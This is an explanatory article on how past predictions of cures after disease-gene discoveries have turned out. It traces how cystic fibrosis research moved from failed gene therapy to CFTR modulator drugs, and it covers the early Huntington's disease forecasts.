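# Promises of cures from gene discovery: the track record and what it implies for confident predictions

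## What finding a disease gene gives, and what remains to be done

In 1989 a team led by Francis Collins and Lap-Chee Tsui identified the gene whose altered form causes cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with mucus and leads to chronic infection. In 1993 doctors began the first trial of gene therapy for the disease, which was meant to give patients' cells a working copy of the gene. Cooney, McCray and Sinn wrote in *Cystic Fibrosis Gene Therapy* (2018) that, 25 years later, US regulators had still not approved one. Pills that make the faulty protein work better did transform the disease. Singer and Budinger's history, *Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award* (2025), dates the main trials of the first pill to 2010 and 2011, and those of the most effective combination to between 2018 and 2021.

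Gene discovery means identifying a gene whose altered form causes a disease or raises the risk of it. Since the 1980s, scientists, companies and journalists have often responded to such discoveries by predicting that a cure was near. Whether those predictions were reasonable depends on what a discovery provides and how much work remains.

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical bases, A, C, G and T, which pair across its two strands. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, divided among 22 numbered chromosomes and the sex chromosomes X and Y. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell uses as instructions, usually for making a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA, then uses the RNA to join amino acids in the right order. A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence. *The Human Genome Project and Its Impact* (Green, 2001) lists kinds of mutation that include single altered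 bases, large deletions, and short repeated sequences that have grown too long.

In a single-gene disease, changes in one gene are enough to cause the illness. Cystic fibrosis is recessive, so a child develops it only after inheriting an altered copy of the gene from each parent. Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that mostly begins in adulthood, is dominant, so one altered copy is enough. In common diseases such as diabetes and heart disease, many genes each have a small effect on risk, and environment and habits also contribute. Collins wrote in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999) that identifying those genes "remains a formidable task". Most of the early successes came from unusual families in which a common disease behaves almost like a single-gene one, as breast cancer does in carriers of *BRCA1* mutations. Four years later, in *Discovering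 genotypes underlying human phenotypes*, Botstein and Risch (2003) counted roughly 1,200 genes for single-gene diseases but still called the genes behind common diseases "considerably more elusive".

### Finding the gene

Researchers found the first disease genes by starting from the proteins they encode. Red blood cells are full of haemoglobin and the RNA for it, which allowed researchers to isolate the haemoglobin genes, altered in sickle-cell disease, in the late 1970s, as Antonarakis recounts in *History of the methodology of disease gene identification* (2021). For most inherited diseases, nobody knew which protein was involved. Positional cloning avoids this problem because researchers first work out where the gene lies on the chromosomes, then what it does.

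Researchers start with families in which several people, preferably over several generations, have the disease, and collect DNA from the sick and the healthy. A wrong diagnosis at this stage can misdirect the whole search. They then compare relatives at genetic markers, which are stretches of DNA that vary from person to person and whose positions are known. The method works because paired chromosomes swap segments when eggs and sperm form, which often separates distant points on a chromosome but seldom separates neighbouring ones. If the sick members of a family nearly always share one version of a marker, and the healthy members lack it, the gene is probably close to that marker.

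Geneticists measure this closeness in centimorgans. When two points are one centimorgan apart, a swap of DNA between paired chromosomes separates them in about one egg or sperm in a hundred. By Green's figures, one centimorgan usually spans 1 to 3 million base pairs. Researchers want large families because, at this distance, a hundred births yield on average only one swap that helps narrow the search. A first pass typically leaves tens of millions of base pairs to look through, and even the best cases leave about a centimorgan.

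Researchers then work from the marker toward the gene by "chromosome walking". They isolate a piece of DNA next to the marker, use its end to find the next overlapping piece, and repeat. The distance was often too great to walk, and *Construction of a general human chromosome jumping library* (*Science*, 1987) described a way to land about 100,000 base pairs from any starting point. Within the region they have isolated, researchers look for sequences that other animals share and that human tissues copy into RNA, since both suggest a gene. They then compare patients with healthy people and try to tell the mutation that causes the disease from harmless variants nearby, which is difficult. The best proof is to put a normal copy of the gene into diseased cells and see whether the defect goes away.

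The two cystic fibrosis papers of September 1989 provided the gene's location, its sequence, a mutation and an informed guess about the protein's function. In *Identification of the cystic fibrosis gene: chromosome walking and jumping*, Rommens, Iannuzzi, Kerem and colleagues (1989) isolated more than 500,000 base pairs of chromosome 7 and picked out the gene among several candidates. In the companion paper, *Identification of the cystic fibrosis gene: cloning and characterization of complementary DNA*, Riordan, Rommens, Kerem and colleagues (1989) reported that the affected tissues make RNA from the gene, and that a deletion of three base pairs removes one amino acid from the protein. They inferred from the sequence that the protein probably sits in a membrane.

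Gene-finding then became much faster. Researchers linked Huntington's disease to a marker on chromosome 4 in 1983 but took ten more years to find the gene, partly because it lies near the tip of the chromosome among repetitive sequences that made chromosome walking difficult. By 1999, according to Collins, a search could sometimes take weeks. Antonarakis puts the rate for single-gene diseases at one gene every four or five years in the 1980s and about one a day in 2021, by which time the total was 4,692. But finding a gene faster does not reduce the work that remains afterwards.

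### From the gene to a treatment

That work begins with finding out what the protein does and what goes wrong when it is altered. For cystic fibrosis the answer came quickly, because physiologists already knew in 1983 that chloride, a component of common salt, passes too poorly through patients' sweat ducts and airways. Singer and Budinger describe how Michael Welsh's laboratory in Iowa showed, soon after the gene's discovery, that the normal gene restores chloride transport in patients' airway cells, and within about another year that the protein is itself a chloride channel, a pore in the cell surface.

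The next step is to decide what change would help, which depends on the mutation as well as the disease. More than 700 mutations cause cystic fibrosis. With the most common, F508del, the protein misfolds and the cell destroys it before it reaches the surface. With G551D, the protein reaches the surface, but its pore stays shut too much of the time. Some other mutations leave the cell with little or no protein. A drug that holds the pore open can't help patients whose cells lack the protein. Dominant diseases can pose a different problem, because the altered protein may itself do the damage, and adding a healthy copy of the gene would leave the harmful one in place. The change also has to be possible to make. Welsh's group got a first sign that it was for F508del in 1992, when they found that the protein reached the surface in cooled cells.

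Developers then need a treatment that makes the change in a living person. It may be a drug molecule, the missing protein made outside the body, or gene therapy. Gene therapy adds, silences or edits genetic material in the patient's cells, and it needs a vector, often a modified virus, to carry it in. Drug developers commonly screen large collections of compounds on cells and keep the few that shift the measurement they care about. The laboratory work on F508del that grew out of such screens was published in 2006, seventeen years after the gene was found. Enough of any treatment has to reach the right cells and keep working there. In cystic fibrosis those are mainly the cells lining the airways, though the disease also damages the pancreas and the liver. Cells in a dish are a poor test of delivery because the researcher can pour the treatment directly onto them.

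Occasionally, most of these steps are unnecessary. Antonarakis's laboratory traced a recessive disease of the retina and heart muscle to the protein that carries taurine into cells. Because taurine is an ordinary nutrient, no one had to invent a drug, and doctors successfully treated the disease with oral taurine immediately after the discovery.

Before a treatment is tested in people, animal tests have to show that the planned dose is not poisonous. Ideally, they also show that the treatment has some effect on the disease, which requires an animal that gets the disease. Mice with an altered cystic fibrosis gene do not develop the lung disease typical of people. Welsh and colleagues did not breed pigs that do until 2008, and findings in the newborn pigs contradicted a common theory of why the airways dry out. In the United States, a developer submits its animal data, manufacturing details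 and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers have 30 days to object before the first trial can start.

Trials in people normally run in three phases. The figures in the table come from *Step 3*, an FDA patient guide to clinical research.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What it has to show | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | What dose the body tolerates, with which immediate side effects | About 70% |
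| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More on safety, and enough about dose and effect to design phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether patients benefit, and which rarer harms appear | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, those shares imply that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through the trials. The figure is rough because the agency does not specify which drugs or years it describes. The trials alone take roughly two to seven years, even if none has to be repeated or delayed to raise money.

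Most of the persuasive evidence comes from phase 3 trials. Researchers usually compare the treatment with a control group that gets a placebo or the existing treatment. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which, so the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. Researchers also choose in advance the outcome they will judge the treatment by, called the endpoint. Some trials use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. In cystic fibrosis, the amount of salt in a patient's sweat can serve as one. A fall in sweat salt is good evidence that a drug has reached its target, but much weaker evidence that the patient will live longer.

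The amount of evidence needed for approval is changing. The FDA's guide for patients still calls for two large controlled trials, but US law has allowed approval on one such trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 on, new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders, Prasad and Makary, made one trial the stated default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). Former officials quoted in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) had concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. By July the agency's acting head was retreating from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies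 issued in journal articles*, so the one-trial default is not settled.

A randomised trial is not feasible for a mutation that only a handful of people carry. The FDA proposed another route for these cases in a non-binding draft, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). Developers would have to identify the specific abnormality, connect it clearly to the disease and aim the therapy directly at it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). Later in 2026, another draft covered the use of a single application to begin trials of several variants of a gene-editing product, as RAPS reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*. Under the proposed framework, knowing the gene becomes part of the evidence that a treatment works, whereas for an ordinary drug it is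 a reason to try the treatment.

After a drug is approved, it still has to reach patients. Someone has to pay for it, doctors have to find the people who qualify, and there may not be many of them. Ivacaftor, the first of the cystic fibrosis pills, suits only about 1 in 20 patients when they take it alone.

A diagnostic test requires almost none of this work. To build one, a laboratory needs to know the mutation and have a way to read DNA, but it doesn't need to know what the protein does, how to correct it or how to deliver a treatment to the lungs. Collins therefore described DNA tests as the most immediate commercial use of gene discovery. Green pointed out that doctors can then tell people they are at risk of a disease but have little to offer them. A test also can't always predict how ill someone will become. In 1999, the test for hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores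 too much iron, could not distinguish people with the mutation who would never show detectable signs from those who would suffer severe organ damage. The disease had otherwise looked ideal for mass screening, because it affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent and regular blood-letting treats it well.

### Three claims that travel together

Geneticists acknowledged this openly even at the height of the excitement. Collins, who by 1999 headed the US genome institute, drew the path from gene to treatment in the first figure of the lecture just quoted, which he gave to the Massachusetts Medical Society. It leads from mapping and cloning a gene to diagnostics and preventive medicine, and, through understanding the basic defect, to gene therapy and drug therapy. The figure shows the passage of time but gives no years. Collins wrote in the caption that new therapies would be "the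 real payoff", but that they "will generally require many more years of intensive research". Green, at the same institute, called the cloning of a disease gene "only the first step" in most cases. It would therefore be unfair to say that geneticists as a group mistook a gene for a cure. But "many more years" could mean five or fifty, so no outcome could have shown the caption to be wrong. The same lecture also described an imagined visit to the doctor in 2010, which can be checked against what happened.

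A promise of a cure usually contains three claims: that a treatment will exist, that it will arrive by a certain date, and that it will cure most patients. People confuse these claims without noticing, though evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. Knowing the cause of a disease is a fair reason to expect a treatment eventually. It helps much less in predicting the date, which depends on all the steps between finding the cause and having a treatment. It hardly helps in predicting how many patients will be cured, which depends on how varied their mutations are and how much damage they have already suffered.

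The claims also differ in how they can be tested. "There will be a treatment" can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline, though it can come true. A claim with a date can be proved wrong, but only if the forecaster has said what counts as success, because a first patient treated, a positive phase 3 trial and an approval can be many years apart. Testing a claim about most patients also requires knowing whether it means everyone with the disease or only those with a suitable mutation, and agreeing on how curing differs from treating.

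Nor can the bolder claims be more probable than the modest ones they include:

P(cures most patients by the date) ≤ P(some treatment by the date) ≤ P(some treatment ever)

The probability of a promise coming true can drop steeply as conditions are added. In an invented example, a treatment has a 90% chance of ever arriving, a 50% chance of meeting the deadline if it arrives, and a 30% chance of curing most patients if it meets the deadline. The full promise then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14%, even though the person making it may feel 90% sure that a treatment will eventually arrive.

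Anyone who predicted in 1989 that the cystic fibrosis gene would lead to a treatment was right, but a prediction that this would happen within twenty years was too optimistic. It was wrong by a little if a successful randomised trial of ivacaftor is enough, and by about a decade if the treatment had to work for people with the most common mutation. These pills have not cured anyone. Singer and Budinger, celebrating them in 2025, still wrote of a cure as a hope, and patients whose mutations leave them with no protein to repair are waiting for a different kind of drug.

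## Cystic fibrosis: the promised gene therapy and the drugs that came instead

In 1989, half of all cystic fibrosis patients died before their mid-20s. When news of the gene came out on 24 August that year, Lap-Chee Tsui said only that the discovery would "open up the door to more focused experiments" on treatments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cause of Cystic Fibrosis Identified* (1989). Robert Beall, the senior medical officer of the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a US charity that had helped to pay for the search, went further. He said parents should be "absolutely optimistic and excited", according to MDedge's *22 Years From One Cystic Fibrosis Breakthrough to Another*. NHPR's *Drug Fulfills Promise Of Research Into Cystic Fibrosis Gene* (2013) reports that scientists correctly expected a genetic test almost at once, but also thought a drug was within reach.

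A year later, in September 1990, two teams reported that they had corrected the defect in cells grown in the laboratory. Michael Welsh in Iowa and Alan Smith of Genzyme worked with patients' airway cells, while Tsui and Francis Collins used pancreas cells from one patient. Both teams used a virus to carry in a healthy copy of the gene, and the cells began to handle salt normally. "We're not talking decades, we're talking years, a few years," Beall said in the Los Angeles Times' *Gene Therapy Offers Hope for Cystic Fibrosis* (1990). In the same article, Welsh was still asking which cells needed the gene, whether all of them did, and what too much of the protein would do.

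Accounts of Beall's forecast differ. The 1990 article lists three possible routes to a cure (gene therapy, delivery of the protein itself, and new drugs), and Beall expected a race between them. Helm (2008), in *Slowed Promise of Gene Therapy*, reports a narrower prediction of a gene therapy cure within the decade, and quotes a Vancouver doctor, Barbara Nakielna, who remembered hearing it at a conference in the early 1990s. One of Nakielna's patients remembered "within five years". The 1990 article deserves the most weight, since hindsight can't have altered it. It is bolder about the date than Helm's version but less committed to one method. Under every version, the deadline had passed by about 2000, when patients had neither a gene therapy nor a drug that acted on the faulty protein.

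Other specialists were nearly as confident. Around the start of 1992, the Seattle lung doctor Bonnie Ramsey told Purvis, in *Laying Siege to A Deadly Gene*, that the next decade would bring a revolution in treatment and that "we can really, truly think about a cure". Ronald Crystal of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose laboratory rats had taken up the human gene from a spray, guaranteed that researchers could correct the defective protein in humans. Correcting the protein is a smaller claim than a cure, but readers of a magazine article about a very sick child could easily miss the difference.

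### The first patients

Researchers had decent reasons to try gene therapy on cystic fibrosis first. One gene causes the disease, the worst damage is in the lungs, and patients already inhaled medicines every day. Richard Boucher, who ran a gene therapy centre in North Carolina, estimated that a cell needed only 10 to 100 molecules of the normal protein to recover, so even an inefficient vector might be enough. The gene and its protein are both called CFTR, short for cystic fibrosis transmembrane conductance regulator.

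In *The Promise of a Cure*, Palca traces the first vector to an idea Crystal had while running in a Washington park in the spring of 1989, some months before anyone had isolated the gene. Crystal reasoned that adenoviruses must be good at getting into lung cells because they cause chest infections. His group removed the viral genes that an adenovirus needs to copy itself and replaced them with a healthy CFTR gene. The new gene would sit in the cell's nucleus without joining the chromosomes, which avoided the risk of switching on a cancer gene. The group accepted that the effect would be temporary, because a cell would not pass the new gene on when it divided.

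In 1992 Congress told the NIH to set up gene therapy centres for cystic fibrosis, and the NIH and the foundation together put more than $50 million into the work, according to Lindee and Mueller (2011), in *Is Cystic Fibrosis Genetic Medicine's Canary?*. That December, a little over three years after the gene's discovery, an NIH committee considered three proposals for trials. Welsh wanted to treat only the lining of the nose, in three patients. Crystal planned to treat the nose and then the lungs of ten patients, examining each patient nine to eleven times with a tube down the airway. James Wilson, who was moving from Michigan to the University of Pennsylvania, planned to treat the lung directly, blocking off an airway for ten minutes to help the virus get in. The committee's main objection was that none of the plans identified which type of cell the gene had to reach, but it approved all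 three with minor changes.

Crystal's team was the first to treat a patient. On 17 April 1993 they squirted the virus into a young man's nose, and the next day they dripped it into his lungs, in a room with filters and low air pressure to keep the virus from escaping. Wilson's team treated its first patient later that year. The treatment would not cure her, because it covered only a small part of one lung, but Wilson told The Daily Pennsylvanian (1993) that he wanted to be able to say, when she came back, "that we have a cure".

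By then Crystal's third patient, who had received the highest dose so far, had developed a fever, a drop in blood pressure and lung inflammation. She recovered within days. In 1994 Crystal told Palca he was still certain that a cure would come, but he declined to predict when, or whether it would use any of the systems then being tested.

### Why the gene did not get into the lungs

Doctors can easily reach the lining of the airways with a spray, but the lining's defences against dust and bacteria also work against the treatment. A layer of mucus traps particles, and tiny beating hairs called cilia sweep the mucus up and out. Viruses have difficulty entering the cells underneath. In cystic fibrosis the mucus is thicker than normal, so patients have a stronger barrier against the gene than healthy people do. When researchers corrected cells in a dish in 1990, they did not have to get past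 these defences.

The first vectors delivered the gene to very few cells. *A new contender enters the race for cystic fibrosis gene therapy* (Dipalo, Gryspeert and Carlon, 2026) reports that in a study of the nasal lining published in 1995, at most 1% of cells received the gene, and the patients' chloride transport did not measurably change. A 1999 trial in the lungs also reached at most 1% of cells and found no correction. Both results were far below the 6 to 10% of cells that early laboratory work had suggested might be enough to restore normal chloride transport, and later studies put the share needed to get mucus moving above 25% (*Cystic Fibrosis Gene Therapy in the UK and Elsewhere*).

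The dose had to be repeated because the airways shed their surface cells every few months, and the new gene is lost with them. But the immune system recognises a virus it has met before. In a trial that reported in 1999, doctors sprayed three doses directly into patients' airways over nine months. Three days after the first dose, the patients' cells contained about 5% of the normal amount of CFTR RNA, and by day 30 the researchers could detect none. The second dose did slightly better in some patients, but the third added nothing.

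The committee's question about target cells went unanswered for a quarter of a century. In the early 1990s John Engelhardt, in Wilson's laboratory, found high levels of the CFTR protein in only about 1% of the cells lining the airways, which are the cells an inhaled vector would reach. Most researchers still assumed that the common ciliated cells were the ones to treat. Studies of individual cells in 2018 and 2021 showed that ciliated cells make hardly any CFTR. Much of it comes from secretory cells and from rare cells called ionocytes. *Combining Gene Therapy with Current Modulator Treatments for Cystic Fibrosis* (Buin, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 60% of the chloride flow in healthy airways to ionocytes. The estimates of how many cells need correcting predate this discovery, and Dipalo and colleagues think fewer may be enough if the gene reaches the right cells.

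Two further problems made it hard to see that the treatment was failing. The mice that researchers bred in 1992 had healthy lungs, because mice have a second chloride channel that the disease does not affect. Experiments on them could show that a gene had arrived but not that it helped a sick lung. In people, the early trials relied on a surrogate endpoint called nasal potential difference. A researcher places one electrode in the nose and another on the forearm, rinses the nose with different salt solutions, and measures how the voltage changes to see whether chloride is crossing the nasal lining. The test is difficult to perform, and its results do not track lung function. Welsh's three patients had normal-looking voltages after treatment, which Beall called "a major milestone" in The Independent. But Lindee and Mueller point out that Welsh's team found neither RNA nor protein from the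 new gene in the treated tissue.

Later trials that measured breathing found little benefit. The usual measure is FEV₁, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of what is expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In a small trial of a different virus, adeno-associated virus, FEV₁ was better thirty days after treatment, but not after sixty. A larger trial between 2003 and 2005 found no improvement. British researchers then wrapped the gene in fat particles instead of a virus and gave patients a dose every month for a year. FEV₁ ended 3.7% better than with placebo, according to *Optimizations of In Vitro Mucus and Cell Culture Models*. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but patients reported no better quality of life, and the researchers judged the effect too small to justify developing that version further.

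Specialists had become skeptical long before. In 1995 an NIH panel concluded that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their results, and J. A. Dodge of Queen's University Belfast wrote that "gene therapy will not cure cystic fibrosis". Lindee and Mueller say hope for a quick cure ended around 1996. BioCentury's *Cystic fibrosis* (1999) reported 11 trials since 1994, with no company past the early phases. It appeared six months before a teenager's death in an unrelated trial, which people often blame for the field's collapse.

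### What the rush may have cost

Some of the people involved believe the enthusiasm for gene therapy delayed the treatment that worked. Raymond Frizzell, a physiologist who took part in the 1990 cell experiments, later recalled that colleagues more or less dropped their other projects to work on getting the gene into lung cells. Patients noticed at the time. On an email list that began in 1994, one complained that "in the gene therapy rush" researchers had ignored drugs, and another described the few scientists still working on drugs as used to rejection by funders. The 1995 NIH panel also worried that, in the hurry to start trials, basic research on the disease had received too little attention.

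It is hard to say how much time this lost. In 1992, Welsh's experiment with cooled cells suggested that the most common faulty protein could be repaired, and in about 1998 the foundation began looking for drug companies. Those six years are a rough upper limit on the delay, and gene therapy can't account for all of them, because drug companies had little interest in such a rare disease. The excitement about gene therapy also attracted federal money and laboratories that cystic fibrosis might not otherwise have had, which is why some patients on the same list defended it.

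The forecasts also burdened families. Lindee and Mueller reprint part of a parent's diary from December 1991. The parent wrote that if a cure was close, a serious infection now could mean that the daughter "would just miss the chance for a full life". The promise of a cure increased the parent's daily responsibility without giving them more control over the disease.

### From 600,000 chemicals to five drugs

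By 1998 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation was forecasting survival of 32 years for its patients, and nothing in development addressed the cause of the disease. Beall, who now ran the foundation, changed course and decided that it would pay companies to look for drugs, an approach the foundation calls venture philanthropy. He telephoned seven companies and two called back. One was Aurora Biosciences in San Diego, which specialized in testing chemicals on cells at high speed and which Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought in 2001. The foundation put more than $75 million into the project over about ten years. The search succeeded, but it took longer than the few years in which Beall had once forecast a cure.

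The researchers grew cells that made the faulty CFTR protein and added chemicals to find any that improved the flow through the channel. Fred Van Goor, who led the work, told NHPR that the team tested more than 600,000 chemicals. Even the best one had to be altered so that patients could swallow it and it would last long enough in the body.

The search produced drugs called CFTR modulators, which work in two ways. A potentiator attaches to a protein that is already at the cell surface and keeps its pore open for longer. Ivacaftor works this way, which is why it suits the mutation G551D. A corrector acts earlier, stabilizing the protein as it folds so that the cell does not destroy it. The most common mutation, F508del, needs both kinds of drug. Buin and colleagues estimate that about 1 to 5% of F508del protein reaches the surface unaided, and what does arrive is unstable and opens poorly.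 Ivacaftor alone therefore has very little surface protein to act on in these patients.

The first combinations paired ivacaftor with one corrector and produced small gains. Vertex then added a second corrector that stabilizes the protein in a different way, and the effect more than tripled. The table shows gains over placebo, in percentage points of predicted FEV₁.

| Drug (US brand name) | US approval | Years since the gene | Patients it first suited | Gain in FEV₁ |
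|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivacaftor (Kalydeco) | 2012 | 22 | G551D, about 4–5% | 10 to 11 |
| Lumacaftor and ivacaftor (Orkambi) | 2015 | 26 | Two copies of F508del, a little under half | 3 to 4 |
| Tezacaftor and ivacaftor (Symdeko) | 2018 | 28 | The same group and some rarer mutations | 4 |
| Elexacaftor, tezacaftor and ivacaftor (Trikafta, in Europe Kaftrio) | 2019 | 30 | At least one copy of F508del, up to 90% | 14 |
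| Vanzacaftor, tezacaftor and deutivacaftor (Alyftrek) | 2024 | 35 | F508del or another mutation that responds | Similar to Trikafta |

Patients take Alyftrek once a day instead of twice. Its main trials compared it with Trikafta rather than placebo and found that patients had the same lung function on both drugs, but somewhat less salt in their sweat on Alyftrek. European regulators approved it in July 2025 for patients aged six and over with at least one mutation outside class I, the group that leaves the cell without working protein (Sucher 2025, *Vertex Presseeinladung*).

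Ramsey, who had expected a revolution in treatment by about 2002, helped to lead the main ivacaftor trial. The revolution came ten years late for one patient in twenty and seventeen years late for most of the rest. Beall had predicted a wait of a few years, but the first drug took 21 years and the one that suited most patients took 29. The 1990 newspaper article had mentioned the approach that eventually worked, drugs that would improve the protein's function, but listed it last, after gene therapy and a plan to deliver the protein directly into the lungs.

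Researchers very probably could not have found these drugs without knowing the gene. They needed its sequence to make cells with a particular mutation, and they tested the chemicals on those cells. They also needed to know the mutations to understand why one drug would help a patient with G551D and do nothing for a patient with F508del. Trials of ivacaftor in patients chosen at random would probably have failed, since 19 out of 20 would have had the wrong mutation.

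A treatment approach that did not depend on the gene offers a rough comparison. In the 1980s researchers in North Carolina noticed that patients' airway cells absorb too much sodium, and by 1992 they had encouraging early trials of amiloride, an old blood-pressure drug that blocks the sodium channel. Purvis reported that a marketable treatment was several years away. In autumn 2026 the Cystic Fibrosis Trust's *Study looking at a new inhaled therapy shares encouraging results* reported that ETD001, a newer blocker of the same channel, had improved lung function in a phase 2 trial, the first drug of its type to do so by an amount that matters to patients. This approach has taken longer than the modulators and still has no approved treatment. One comparison can't settle whether pursuing the gene delayed treatment, since sodium may be a worse target, but this one doesn't support that idea.

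### What the drugs have changed

The most recent figures are from France, where about 80 patients a year had lung transplants for cystic fibrosis in the years before Kaftrio. Now about ten a year do, with 11 in 2025, according to Anato, Lafourcade and Bessou (2026), in *Registre français de la mucoviscidose*. Of the 8,186 people in the French registry, 72.3% take a modulator, nearly all of them Kaftrio. Average FEV₁ is 80.8% of the predicted value in adults and above 100% in children. One patient in five is now over 40, up from 13.8% in 2019.

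Other countries have seen similar improvements. Orenti (2026), using registry data from 20 European countries, found that the average FEV₁ of adults without a transplant rose from 66.1% to 78.8% between 2014 and 2024. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *2024 Patient Registry Highlights* report a large fall in US lung transplants. Median predicted survival in the United States rose from 34 years for people born in 2000–2004 to 46 for those born in 2015–2019 and 65 for those born in 2020–2024. The last figure is a projection that assumes today's death rates will hold for the rest of these children's lives, which is hopeful because nobody has taken the drugs for more than about fifteen years.

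Registries have no control group, and survival had already risen by about eight years between 1989 and 2009, before any modulator existed, thanks to better antibiotics, nutrition and airway care. But that gradual improvement can't explain why transplants fell by more than four fifths within a few years of one drug's arrival, especially when French patients are using fewer inhaled antibiotics and other lung treatments than before. Randomised trials had already shown that the drug improves breathing. Together, the trial and registry evidence makes a strong case that modulators caused most of the recent change.

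The drugs have not made patients healthy. In a French study of adults on Kaftrio, nearly a third were still losing lung function at a significant rate. About one British patient in five still needs intravenous antibiotics regularly, according to the Cystic Fibrosis Trust. Side effects can include liver damage, high blood pressure and depression. Starting early seems to matter. In French adolescents, a year of Kaftrio partly reversed airway widening that doctors had thought permanent, while many older patients began treatment after decades of scarring. Patients now live long enough to develop the diseases of middle age, which the French registry has begun to record, with cancer in 7.2% of those over 40.

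### The patients still waiting for gene therapy

In 2024 the US registry included 2,387 people whose mutations made them ineligible for any modulator. Buin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of European patients have no effective treatment, and *F/HN-pseudotyped lentiviral vector efficiently transduces non-human primate airways* gives a figure of 10 to 15% worldwide, including people who cannot tolerate the drugs. Most ineligible patients make no CFTR protein, or too little for a drug to act on. One ineligible patient, Jacob Witten, works on gene therapy for the disease and calls gene therapy the only hope of a cure in *Trying to Cure My Cystic Fibrosis* (2026).

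Percentages of known patients also leave out people who haven't been diagnosed. Only about 90,000 of the estimated 188,000 people with cystic fibrosis in 96 countries have a diagnosis. F508del is mainly a European mutation, and Chinese patients tend to carry other mutations. Price is another barrier. Ivacaftor cost about $300,000 a year when it was new.

The old plan of supplying a working gene still makes sense for patients with no protein to repair, but progress in 2026 has been mixed. In February, the sponsor stopped a trial of the first lentiviral vector, a type of virus that inserts its gene permanently into the cell's DNA, and released no data. In May, Vertex dropped its inhaled RNA treatment, VX-522, because patients tolerated it badly. Three other RNA treatments remain in early trials, along with two treatments that use adeno-associated viruses and one that uses a modified herpes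 virus.

Delivery has improved greatly. In September 2026 the developers of the herpes vector reported that it reached about 36% of the airway cells in patients' samples. With one of the adeno-associated viruses, at least 40% of sampled cells contained RNA from the new gene. Both figures are above the 25% that laboratory studies suggest is necessary, and the vectors of the 1990s reached only 1%. Nobody knows whether these are the cells that matter, how long the effect lasts, or whether a second dose will work as well as the first. The share of cells reached is a surrogate, like the nasal voltage in 1993, and no gene therapy for the disease has entered phase 3. If one succeeds, its first users will probably be the tenth of patients whom the pills cannot help, whereas Beall in 1990 was talking about everyone with the disease.

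## Huntington's disease: a known cause and no approved treatment that slows it

Scientists found the Huntington's gene four years after the cystic fibrosis gene, but in late 2026 there was still no approved drug that slows the disease. Huntington's affects roughly one person in 10,000. It usually begins between the ages of 35 and 45 with changes in mood and thinking, followed by jerking movements called chorea, and it kills about 10 to 20 years after it begins. Each child of a patient has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

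The search for the gene started with luck. James Gusella, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital, began looking around 1980 for a genetic marker for the disease. He told Harper (2011), in *James Gusella & Marcy MacDonald*, that many colleagues doubted human DNA varied enough for the method to work. According to Discover's *Hunting Down Huntington's*, Gusella thought he might need 300 DNA probes to cover the genome, but one of the first dozen gave a faint signal in an American family. Its LOD score, the base-10 logarithm of the odds that a marker and a disease gene are linked, was 1.65, or odds of about 45 to 1. The usual standard is 3, or 1,000 to 1. The proof came from a huge family around Lake Maracaibo in Venezuela. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's, had been collecting their blood since 1981. *A polymorphic DNA marker genetically linked to Huntington's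 disease* (1983), by Gusella, Wexler and colleagues, placed the gene on chromosome 4.

Finding the gene itself took another ten years. In 1990 the researchers realised they had been searching the wrong stretch of the chromosome, about 2 million base pairs from where the gene turned out to be. In the Los Angeles Times' *UCI Sleuth Glad Science Got Its Gene* (1993), John Wasmuth, whose California laboratory had joined the hunt in 1985, admitted to having repeatedly forecast success "in a year, in a year". His forecasts were wrong for years, even though he was an expert predicting the next step of a project already under way and anyone could check the result.

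### What people expected in 1993

The most hopeful statement came before the gene was found. In November 1987, Jack Penney, scientific director of the Huntington's Disease Society of America, said that finding the gene would give a completely accurate test and that "we may be able to cure or prevent the disease", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetic Marker Helps Pinpoint Causes of Huntington’s*.

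When a group of 58 scientists announced the gene in March 1993, most of them were careful. Gusella warned that it was too early to know whether a treatment would be possible, according to the Roanoke Times' *GENE THAT CAUSES HUNTINGTON'S FOUND AFTER 10-YEAR SEARCH* (1993). MIT News' *Huntington's Disease gene is found* said a cure "could take years to develop". In *Huntington's Gene Located*, Hsu and Oransky quoted a spokesman for the Huntington's society as "tremendously hopeful in the long term", but their article carried the bolder subheading "Finding May Lead to Cure for Disease".

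Sarah Tabrizi, a London neurologist, told a conference in 2023 that after the gene was cloned, "everyone thought there was going to be a treatment right around the corner", BioWorld reported. Newspaper coverage from March 1993 doesn't show that everyone was so confident, though scientists may have been less guarded among themselves than with reporters. Families certainly hoped for something soon. One 31-year-old woman, whose mother had fallen ill at 38, told the Los Angeles Times for its article *Breakthrough Gives Hope to O.C. Mother* that "it is likely that some sort of treatment will be available" before the disease could affect her. None of the scientists quoted had given her a date, and when she reached 38, around 2000, there was still no drug that slowed the disease.

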